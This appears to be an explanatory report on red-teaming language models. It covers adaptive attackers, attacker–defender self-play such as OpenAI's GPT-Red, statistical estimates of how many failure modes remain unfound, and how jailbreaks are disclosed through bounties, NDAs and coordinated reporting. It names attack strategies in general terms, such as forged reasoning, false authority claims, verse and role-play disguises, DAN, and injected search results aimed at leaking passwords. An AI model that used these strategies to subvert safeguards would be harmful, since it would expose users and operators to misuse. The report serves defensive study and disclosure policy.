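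Changing the attacker can expose a weakness in a safeguard, even when the new attacker makes far fewer attempts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against two automated attackers. One safeguard, a filter, let through 3% of attacks from a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best prompts and tried a median of 720 candidates per request. It let through 19% from an attacker based on a language model, which tried a median of only 24. A developer who tested with only the genetic search would have picked this filter as the safeguard most worth keeping, although its performance varied the most between the two attackers.

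### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares these failures with earlier research on image recognition. Training a model on a fixed set of misleading images gave little protection against an adaptive attacker. Models became meaningfully harder to fool only when training kept generating new misleading images against the current version of the model, and they resisted only the kinds of image generated in training.

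OpenAI uses a similar approach with GPT-Red. Each training round pairs a task for an AI agent, such as searching a company's files, with one of several defending models. The program chooses a place where a real attacker could plausibly insert text, such as a single search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking a password. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender, sees how it responds and submits a final attack. Automated checks give no reward for attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text an outsider could not reach. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place, and both models learn from the result.

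In self-play, an attacker and a defender train against each other. In OpenAI's experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early in training, and more elaborate ones, such as forged reasoning, came later. Training against an improving attacker made defenders more robust than training against a fixed one, and did so faster.

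In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI found that adding defenders with different strengths made the attacks more varied. Suppose the shop has three versions of its assistant. The first resists stories but gives in to people who falsely claim to be the manager, the second does the reverse, and the third resists both but gives in to a series of requests for small favours. An attacker that always claims to be the manager beats only the first. One that tests each assistant and picks the right strategy beats all three and earns three times the reward. The attacker therefore gets more reward by varying its strategy, even though it is rewarded only for success and has no novelty score to exploit.

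OpenAI checked this by training an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then testing whether attacks that beat one defender also beat the other eight. They did not always do so, which means the attacker had found some weaknesses specific to particular models. But this variety depends on differences between the defenders. If they all share a weakness, one attack can beat them all, and the attacker gains nothing by finding another.

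OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, but held some back for testing. These included the stronger half of a collection of attacks, one dataset from each type of task, and everything that involved coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these groups, and 89% in the best group. Separately, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from a 2025 contest and succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for that contest.

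These tests vary in how new the attacks were. The stronger half came from the same attacker as the weaker half, so the two probably share many strategies. Holding out coding tasks changes the setting more than the strategy. The contest attacks came from people, but they were static and predated GPT-5.6. MetaSecAlign had also done well against static attacks. On forged-reasoning attacks, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. This shows how well a model can learn to resist a strategy that an attacker has found, but not how it would handle one that GPT-Red never discovered.

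The figure of less than 4% is more impressive because GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks. But OpenAI built both models and ran the evaluation, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do better. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked the defenders from two earlier projects that had also trained attackers and defenders together. Their attacker, which keeps adding to its collection of strategies, succeeded more than 92% of the time against all of them. Qi and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a far larger scale, so GPT-5.6 may hold up better. Testing this would require an independent team to attack GPT-5.6 with its own strategies.

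The results are also stronger evidence about prompt injection than about jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on getting models to produce forbidden content and on attacks that develop over several messages or use images.

Qi and colleagues train their filter not to treat a familiar disguise as proof of harm. Their attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests, and the filter has to tell them apart. A filter that blocked every role-play prompt, for example, would wrongly block the harmless ones, so it has to learn to judge the underlying request. The trained filter caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine benchmarks and let through nearly all ordinary harmless ones.

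A defender trained only against its own attacker can fail on attacks that are already catalogued. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker and defender trained together, and the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. The defender then did poorly on unfamiliar jailbreaks, including DAN, one of the best-known personas. The paper suggests that the narrow range of training attacks may be to blame and recommends adding varied jailbreaks from outside sources, which an existing catalogue can supply.

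## Estimating how many failure modes remain unfound

OpenAI could test GPT-5.6 only on attacks that someone had already found. A developer can estimate how many failure modes are missing from a record by looking at how often each recorded one has turned up. If the same few failures keep coming back, the testers have probably found most of what they are able to find. If most failures appear in only one report, many others probably remain unfound.

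Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species remain unfound. In the early 1940s Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two years. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a related problem while breaking codes at Bletchley Park, and Good published their method in 1953, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

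### The Good–Turing estimate and the Chao1 bound

Suppose the online shop's owner has collected 200 valid reports, which describe 60 distinct failure modes. Thirty modes appear in one report each, ten appear in two, and the other 20 share the remaining 150 reports. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next report is new ≈ f1 ÷ n

where f1 is the number of modes seen once and n is the number of reports. Here it is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%, so the owner can expect to read about seven more reports before finding a new failure mode.

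This works because each of the 200 reports can be treated as if it were the next to arrive and compared with the other 199. Thirty of them would count as new, because their failure modes appear in no other report. If the next report comes from the same process as the earlier ones, its chance of being new should also be about 30 in 200.

A formula called Chao1, which Anne Chao published in 1984, estimates the smallest number of modes that are likely to be missing:

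unseen modes ≥ about f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

where f2 is the number of modes seen twice. In the shop, 30² ÷ (2 × 10) gives 45. The assistant therefore has at least about 105 failure modes, and the testers have found at most about 57% of them.

The formula is exact, on average, when all the rare modes are equally likely. If each is expected to turn up λ times in 200 reports, the number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. Here 10 modes were seen twice and 30 were seen once, so λ/2 is 1/3 and λ is 2/3. The number seen once should be λ times the number unseen, so the number unseen is 30 ÷ (2/3), or 45. If some modes are much rarer than others, the true number is higher. A thousand more modes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given report, would add only 0.2 sightings on average to the 200 reports, so the estimate would barely change.

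The estimate of 45 is uncertain. If three of the ten modes seen twice had turned up only once, the formula would give 33² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 78. Neither formula accounts for harm, so the owner can't tell from them whether the missing modes are trivial or severe.

### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of altered inputs to find faults. The "species" were the different paths that inputs take through the code. In the main example, the fuzzer AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, an image-reading library, for a week.

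| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 78% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,090 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 98% |

Between half a day and a full day of testing, the estimated chance of a discovery fell about ninefold. Without these estimates, a tester would see little more than the number of paths and the time since the last discovery. That time fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds over the same period, which would wrongly suggest that discoveries were speeding up.

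AFL did not crash the library during the week. The estimate is still useful because, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the chance of finding anything new is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new fault. Testers can therefore put a number on the remaining risk even when they have found no faults.

Böhme tested the method on six programs, with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But for libjpeg-turbo, an estimate that was supposed to be a minimum was too high. The method estimated that the 4,944 paths found by then were 78% of the total, which implies about 6,370 paths, but by the end of the week the estimated total was only 5,408. This probably happened because AFL builds on earlier inputs that produced interesting results instead of choosing inputs at random. Böhme also notes that the results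 cover only inputs that AFL can generate.

The same framework can predict what further testing will bring:

new modes in the next m reports ≈ u × [1 − (1 − f1 ÷ (n × u + f1))^m]

where u is the estimated number of unseen modes. For the shop, with u = 45, the formula predicts about 22 new modes in the next 200 reports, compared with 60 in the first 200. The owner can weigh this against the cost of another round. Böhme cites advice from ecologists not to predict beyond twice the size of the original sample, so the owner should not use the formula to guess what 2,000 more reports would bring.

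### Why the estimates can mislead in red-teaming

The owner's 15% applies to the next report from the same testers working in the same way. A criminal who reads the public catalogues and avoids everything in them may find fewer failures, but a much larger share of them will be new. The same may be true of a tester who speaks a language that none of the others knows.

Testers who copy one another cause the opposite error. Suppose 200 more reports arrive from people who all run the same AI tool, which finds only the 20 most common modes. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 15% to 7.5% (30 ÷ 400), although nobody has explored anything new.

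Another method, capture–recapture, compares what two teams find separately:

total modes ≈ (team A's modes × team B's modes) ÷ modes found by both

If team A finds 40 modes, team B finds 30 and they have 20 in common, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are missing. If they would have had only 12 in common without their shared tools, the estimate would have been 100. Software engineers have used the method since Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 design reviews, but *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that the true number of defects in those reviews was unknown.

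Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, estimated how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from several incomplete logs and compared the estimates with the true number. In the main test, which disrupted real logging software, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs analysed. Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of problems with their data. In a simulation where two of the logs lost somewhat more of the actions that a third record could not show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was hardly any wider. In red-teaming, a failure that is hard for every team to find could cause the same error, and no one could detect the error from the result alone.

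Models also change while reports come in. If the owner repairs a failure after one report, nobody can report it again, so it remains in the "seen once" group and raises both estimates. An update may also add failures that the old reports don't cover. Even models produced by the same training may not share their weaknesses, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). An estimate for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next version.

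False reports inflate the estimates because they rarely match one another. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) describes this pattern in Samba, a file-sharing program, where perhaps a third of valid security bugs are now reported more than once but the invalid reports all seem to be invalid in different ways. If the shop's validators accepted ten false reports, each describing a different failure, the chance that the next report is new would appear to rise from 15% to 19% (40 ÷ 210), and the minimum number of unseen modes from 45 to 80.

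Automated checking makes this a serious risk. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared an AI judge with human annotators on twelve models and found that about 60% of the responses the judge counted as successful attacks really were. Snyk (2026), which sells a competing type of scanner, tested AI code reviews and examined 161 findings that were missing from its own scanner's list. Eighty appeared in only one of five identical runs, and 22 appeared in all five. A model can mistake harmless code for a vulnerability, as *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) notes, so the counts alone don't show how many of the 80 are real flaws that are hard to find.

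The estimates also depend on how finely the record divides failures. If the owner grouped the 60 modes under 12 broad strategies, each with several reports, f1 would be zero and the record would look complete. If each wording counted as its own mode, nearly all 200 reports would be unique and the Good–Turing estimate would approach 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to the situations a machine-learning system encounters in use, treats the choice of unit as a key step.

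A red team can instead count similar reports as matches. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies the chance that a new item will be close to one seen a given number of times. The worst-case error in estimating this chance shrinks with sample size at the same rate as when only identical items count, however much the groups of similar items overlap. But the result applies to random samples and a similarity rule chosen in advance, so a red team would still have to decide what makes two attacks similar.

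### How paying only for first discovery removes the data

All these methods need duplicate reports, but testers have little reason to report a duplicate that earns nothing. Suppose the testers find the same 200 failures as before, of which 60 are the first of their kind and 140 are repeats. The table shows how the estimates change when testers don't report some or all of the repeats.

| Repeats reported | Reports | Modes seen once | Modes seen twice | Chance that the next report is new | Unseen modes (minimum) |
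|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 30 | 10 | 15% | 45 |
| One in five | 88 | About 43 | About 10 | 49% | About 92 |
| None | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% | No estimate |

All three rows describe the same assistant and the same discoveries by testers. When testers report only one repeat in five, many common failures look rare, and the estimated minimum doubles. If they report no repeats, Chao1 would require dividing by zero. The 100% figure is correct in a narrow sense, since testers now submit only new failures, but it would be the same whether they had found nearly all the failures or only a few.

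The organiser can still track how long new failures take to appear, but in Böhme's experiment the number of inputs since the last discovery was a very erratic indicator, with swings of up to four orders of magnitude. A slowdown in a bounty could also mean that testers have lost interest.

Letting testers see the record as it grows helps discovery but makes this problem worse, because they stop producing the repeats that an estimate needs. An organiser could run occasional separate survey rounds for the estimate, in which testers cannot see the record and earn a small amount for every valid failure, including repeats. At $5 each, the 140 repeats in the example would cost $700. Alternatively, if testers work on the organiser's platform, the platform can log every attempt, and validators can classify a random sample of the successes. The sample would include repeats that testers did not submit.

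### How often people find the same software flaw

Conventional bug bounties provide the best data on duplicates. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in four software products and found that at least two separate parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 21.9% for the Android operating system, 14.0% for the Firefox browser, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library. Earlier studies had found lower rates, including just under 8% for Microsoft products and 4.6% for Chrome. A later study, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), used the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws in Chromium and Firefox are to find.

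Counting duplicates proved difficult even with good records. Herr and colleagues had to revise the first version of their paper because some apparent duplicates in Chrome's database came from the same person or from Google's own testing software. OpenSSL's records, by contrast, missed a real duplicate. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but the records list only one.

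Most important, people have little reason to report a flaw once a repair is public, so the data cover only the period before that. Partly for this reason, Chao1 does not give a credible estimate of Chrome's unseen flaws. About 1,603 of its flaws had one report and roughly 156 had two, which gives a minimum of about 8,200 unseen flaws, more than four times the 1,798 on record. But many flaws may have only one report because Google repaired them before anyone else could find them, and Chrome's code changed constantly over the nine years. A red-teaming bounty would have the same difficulty if failures were repaired quickly.

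Rediscovery rates can also vary with severity. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws were rediscovered, compared with 28.1% in the next tier. If AI failures follow the same pattern, an estimate that combines all failures will overstate how complete the record of severe ones is. The shop's owner should make a separate estimate for severe failures, though each estimate would then rest on fewer reports.

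AI tools have since made duplicates much more common. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer quoted in Willison (2026), said the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now receives five to ten a day. Duplicates, which he said had never happened before, now arrive daily. The kernel's *security bugs* page tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day.

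A high rate of rediscovery may reflect people using the same tools rather than a shortage of remaining flaws. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, blames duplicates on this shared use of tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. If he is right, the tools search in similar places, and a different tool might still find many more flaws.

### Forecasts for language models

There is little evidence from AI red-teaming itself. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of known failure modes in a given use of a language model grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. If so, going from 100 failures to 1,000 would add as many modes as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper presents this as an assumption that still needs to be tested. Existing studies report the total number of kinds of error they found, but not how that number grew as they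 examined more failures. Theodoro cites one study that used capture–recapture to estimate how complete an AI security audit was. Another study applied the method to AI judges looking for labelling errors, and its intervals were too wide to improve on a simple count.

Researchers have made more progress in forecasting how often a known type of failure will occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's probability of producing a chosen harmful behaviour, then use the ten highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts.

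The method assumes that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln p for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works 0.1% of the time (−ln p = 6.9) and the most dangerous of 1,000 works 1% of the time (−ln p = 4.6). The factor is two-thirds, so the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should work about 4.6% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 13%.

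To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and tested them on Claude models of the time. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would fall within it if the true probability were 10%, but such a forecast may be enough to warn a developer that a small test has missed a serious problem.

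*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar forecast. It estimates the share of prompts that exceed a given level of risk, then uses the same formula as for repeated attempts to calculate the chance that a new set contains at least one such prompt. The researchers used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to forecast the risk in the other 70%, which is only about twice as large as their sample.

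Some prompts seem safe after a few attempts but fail later. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using early results to predict which ones are most likely to do this, and testing those more.

These forecasts all require researchers to name the harmful behaviour in advance, so they cannot estimate how many kinds of failure are missing from a catalogue. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and did not study attackers who adapt.

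The organisers of a bounty that kept duplicate reports could run the missing test on their existing records. They could draw random samples of 50, 100 and 200 reports, count the distinct failure modes in each, and check whether the count levels off as the samples get larger.

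## Publishing or withholding newly found attacks

Anyone who finds a new attack, and any organiser who pays for one, has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. Publishing the attack helps other developers build defences and lets later testers see which attacks are already known, but it also gives the attack to people who would misuse it.

### Five ways to handle a finding

Suppose a tester has written a poem that gets unauthorised discounts from the online shop's assistant.

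| What the tester does | Who gains | Effect on later judgements of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the poem and explains it | All developers, researchers who want to check the claim, and attackers | Anyone can recognise a repeat |
| Publishes the fact that verse works, but not the poem | Developers and researchers who can write their own test, and skilled attackers | Anyone can recognise the strategy, but not a copy of the poem |
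| Tells the shop first and publishes later | The shop at first, then everyone | Until publication, a second finder seems to be the first |
| Shares it with a vetted group | Members of the group | Members can recognise a repeat, but outsiders can't check their decision |
| Keeps it secret | The tester, and anyone who buys it | The next person to report it counts as the first |

OpenAI's 2025 contest led to public write-ups. OpenAI can't repair the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded, so a long delay in publishing would have done little to protect those copies. The people who run them can add their own filters, but only if they know what to block.

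Withholding the working text stops people who can only copy it, but not attackers who can write their own. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Withholding the text also makes a claim harder to check. If a researcher tests the claim with their own poems and they fail, the original claim may be false or the new poems may be worse.

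A newly found attack can go unpublished for months. In April 2026, 0DIN (2026), a bounty programme run by Mozilla, published an entry for a low-severity jailbreak with a disclosure date of July 2025. The entry names 18 affected models from seven companies. In the almost nine months between those dates, another tester could have found the same jailbreak, searched the public catalogue and reported it as new in good faith.

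### When openness protects people and when secrecy does

Some developers do not act on private reports. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes prompt-injection flaws that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported privately to the companies responsible. Many of the companies did not fix them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that a model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from responding, because a written record of a risk could help prove negligence. Publication makes a report harder to ignore and lets other developers act on it. With the rapid-response method that Peng and colleagues tested, one published example could be enough to train a filter against a whole strategy.

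But nobody can take back a published attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more disclosure, yet they oppose posting a powerful jailbreak before developers have fixed it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If an attack can extract usable instructions for a weapon, publishing it even a few days before a fix may be too dangerous.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks can give a technique a zero for ease of discovery because a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That score is reasonable only if nobody else is likely to find the technique. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in conventional software, most of them serious, and found that about one in eight had been reported by at least two parties.

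The better choice depends on how quickly the developer would act without publicity and how likely criminals are to find the attack themselves. Suppose publishing the poem would make the shop repair the flaw within a month, while a private report would take a year to have the same effect. Publication then exposes the shop for one month. Under secrecy, suppose criminals have a 5% chance each month of discovering the trick and can use it from the following month. The expected exposure is

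12 − (1 − 0.95^12) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 2.8 months

Here publication is safer. If the criminals' monthly chance is only 1%, the expected exposure under secrecy falls to about 0.6 months, and secrecy is safer. Secrecy is also safer if the shop would repair the flaw within a month either way. The calculation favors publication too much, because it treats a month in which everyone knows the trick as no worse than a month in which only one gang does.

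In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer about the attack privately and publishes it after an agreed delay, or embargo. The aim is to keep the pressure that publication puts on the developer without exposing the attack early. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, embargoes in conventional security used to last a few months, and finders could warn other affected companies in the meantime.

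People disagree about whether an embargo of a few months is long enough for AI. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and Levermore expected many AI problems to go unfixed until there was a new model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can already block whole classes of jailbreak using a few examples. Both views can be right, because a new filter may stop the reported strategy long before anyone repairs the underlying weakness. If the embargo ends when the filter is ready, attackers can still exploit that weakness in another way.

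### Confidentiality terms in bounties

Testers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's biology bounty give up most of these choices, because both companies require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). According to the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, though participants may say publicly that the programme exists. In its bounty for conventional security flaws, however, Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose what they find.

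Even a repaired jailbreak may still work on another company's model, which is a reason to keep it confidential. It is also a reason to warn the other company, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether the agreements allow this.

Secrecy also makes it hard for testers to tell whether a finding meets Anthropic's novelty condition. Earlier participants can't reveal what they found, so a newcomer may spend weeks on a technique that the company has already paid for. These findings are also missing from public catalogues, so two developers could each pay for the same technique as a new discovery.

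Some skilled people may refuse to take part if they have to sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's bounty but thought an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask". A few online comments can't show how many testers a bounty loses this way. Those who stay out may publish the flaws they find instead, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that many people already post such flaws on Twitter.

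Anthropic uses looser terms for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one for its Fable 5 model without signing an NDA, though Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser terms to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up this channel after the US government cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak.

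The type of harm could also justify some of the difference. Anthropic illustrates its severity scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Instructions for a biological weapon may not become harmless in this way. This is a reason to keep harmful outputs secret for longer, but not necessarily to withhold the general idea behind the jailbreak.

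Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements along these lines. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but testers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. A catalogue could then list the strategy and its date, which is most of what someone needs to judge whether an attack is new.

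The two authors also write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons of mass destruction. This claim is too strong for at least one company, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that extract information about biological threats.

### Pliny's withheld technique

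A researcher who posts under the name Pliny claimed to have broken Fable 5, and Anthropic disputed the claim in June 2026. Pliny had posted screenshots, so there was some evidence to debate. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company says a true jailbreak must get past the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities.

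In July, Pliny announced that he was withholding a technique that he said worked on all major models. Keeping the text private avoids giving it to criminals, but outsiders then have only his word that the technique exists. An independent judge could test such a claim by choosing the forbidden questions and running the technique from the judge's own account, which would rule out forged outputs and cherry-picked successes. The judge would have to see the text, and the developers' servers would receive it, as they do every prompt to a hosted model. A developer may therefore already have a withheld jailbreak in its logs without having noticed it.

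Pliny's announcement does little to establish who found the technique first. If someone else reported a similar technique in August, nobody could tell from the post whether it was the same one. A digital fingerprint of the text would have settled that, but it would not have shown whether the technique worked. A rule that gives priority to the first report would credit the August tester. That seems right for a bounty, because an announcement without details gives developers nothing to fix.

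Unpublished claims can still have large effects. In June 2026, days after Fable 5 launched, the US government cut off access to it. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the decision and concluded that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders could not judge whether the company or the government was right without seeing the evidence.

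Fable 5 was available again by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This is evidence that a developer can block a specific technique within weeks, but the figure does not cover other ways to get the same result. Anthropic also made Fable 5's filters more cautious than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless requests.

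### Attacks that work on several companies' models

Since 1988, conventional software has had an organisation for handling shared flaws, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It takes in reports, contacts the affected companies and helps them agree when to publish. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) contrasted this system with the improvised reporting of harms from AI and called for a specialised process that covers more than security flaws. Members of the same research community tried out their ideas with hundreds of red-teamers at DEF CON. In 2025 Longpre and others developed the proposal further and defined reportable flaws broadly.

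*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three let reporters stay anonymous. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

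Warning everyone is therefore usually left to the finder. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, people who discover a security vulnerability in several AI services should report it to each organisation separately. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A tester who has already won a bounty from one developer has little reason to spend that time, even if the NDA allows the reports.

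With FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues try to reduce this work to one form. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The software uses the answers to prepare a machine-readable report and suggest developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it, and the finder chooses among them. When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, where experts review reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

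FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports it processes. This is a sensible precaution, because Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. But a bounty organiser therefore couldn't use FLARE-AI to establish who reported an attack first, and would have to rely on CERT/CC or another recipient to confirm when a report arrived. The form classifies flaws using OWASP's broad categories, so an organiser would also need the finder's own description to compare strategies.

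Telling more developers protects more users but makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients had a 2% chance of revealing an attack before the embargo ended, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. In October 2026, for example, news of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, leaked before the planned disclosure. According to an account on Willison's weblog, a security firm then mistakenly published a video of a working attack. Copies spread after the firm deleted it, and the video helped other people develop their own attacks.

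Developers also repair flaws at different speeds. Suppose the verse trick works on five shops' assistants, and four shops fix it within a month. Publishing then would expose the fifth shop's customers, but waiting for every fix would let the slowest company delay publication indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would warn all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. It would also grade the attack's severity, pay the finder from a fund supported by the developers, and publish how long each model took to repair. Its catalogue could list all five assistants under one entry, so that the attack counted as one discovery.

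### A catalogue with a public part and a hidden part

An organiser can also publish some attacks for training and hide others for testing. OpenAI did something similar internally when it held back some of GPT-Red's attacks to test GPT-5.6. If developers never see the hidden attacks, they can't raise their scores by training on them.

Suppose a shared record contains 12 strategies, with 40 attacks for each. The organiser picks four strategies at random, hides all 160 of their attacks and publishes the other 320. A filter trained on the public attacks blocks 95% of them but only 60% of the hidden ones. The hidden attacks might simply be harder, so the organiser also tests the version of the filter from before this training. If that version blocked 30% of each set, difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The training helped against both sets, but much more against strategies the filter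 had seen. If the organiser had instead hidden a random selection of attacks, all 12 strategies would still be in the public set, and the test wouldn't show how the filter performs against unseen strategies.

With only four hidden strategies, the result on one can change the hidden score by 25 points. Hiding more strategies would make the test more reliable but leave developers with less to train on. In this example, developers already lack a third of the known strategies, and their products may remain vulnerable to all of those. The organiser should therefore tell developers about any severe failure at once, even though the strategy that caused it can then no longer serve as a hidden test.

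Withholding attacks also stops outsiders from checking the test. JailbreakBench is public, so anyone can see that the 200 prompts on which the detector protectai-v2 scored zero contain no injections or jailbreaks. In a hidden set, this kind of mismatch between test and detector could go unnoticed. The organiser could publish the number of strategies and attacks and let an independent auditor read the hidden attacks. It could also release each set in full when retiring it, so that outsiders could check old scores, though too late to influence decisions that relied on them.

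Hidden attacks do not stay hidden forever, because testing a hosted model means sending them to its developer's computers. The organiser therefore needs a promise that the developer won't train on them, or a way to run the model elsewhere. Scores also leak information. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a filter, each of which would block 60% of such attacks in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores on the 160 hidden attacks will average about 67%. The developer can then report a seven-point improvement that is only luck, without having seen any of the attacks. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this problem.

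A bounty can also leak the hidden part. If a tester submits an attack that is already in it and the organiser rejects the submission as a duplicate, the tester learns that the hidden part contains that attack. The organiser could instead pay for the attack and move it to the public part, since at least one outsider has now found it. The organiser would be paying for an attack it already knew, but this keeps the rest of the hidden part secret and treats the tester fairly.

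The organiser has to keep replacing hidden attacks as they become known. If each had a 5% chance per month of becoming public, 54% would still be hidden after a year and 29% after two. A novelty bounty could supply replacements if the organiser held new findings back for a fixed period before publishing them. But coordinated disclosure requires the organiser to warn every affected developer about an attack. After that, the organiser can still use the attack to test their repairs, but needs another to test how their models handle something unfamiliar.
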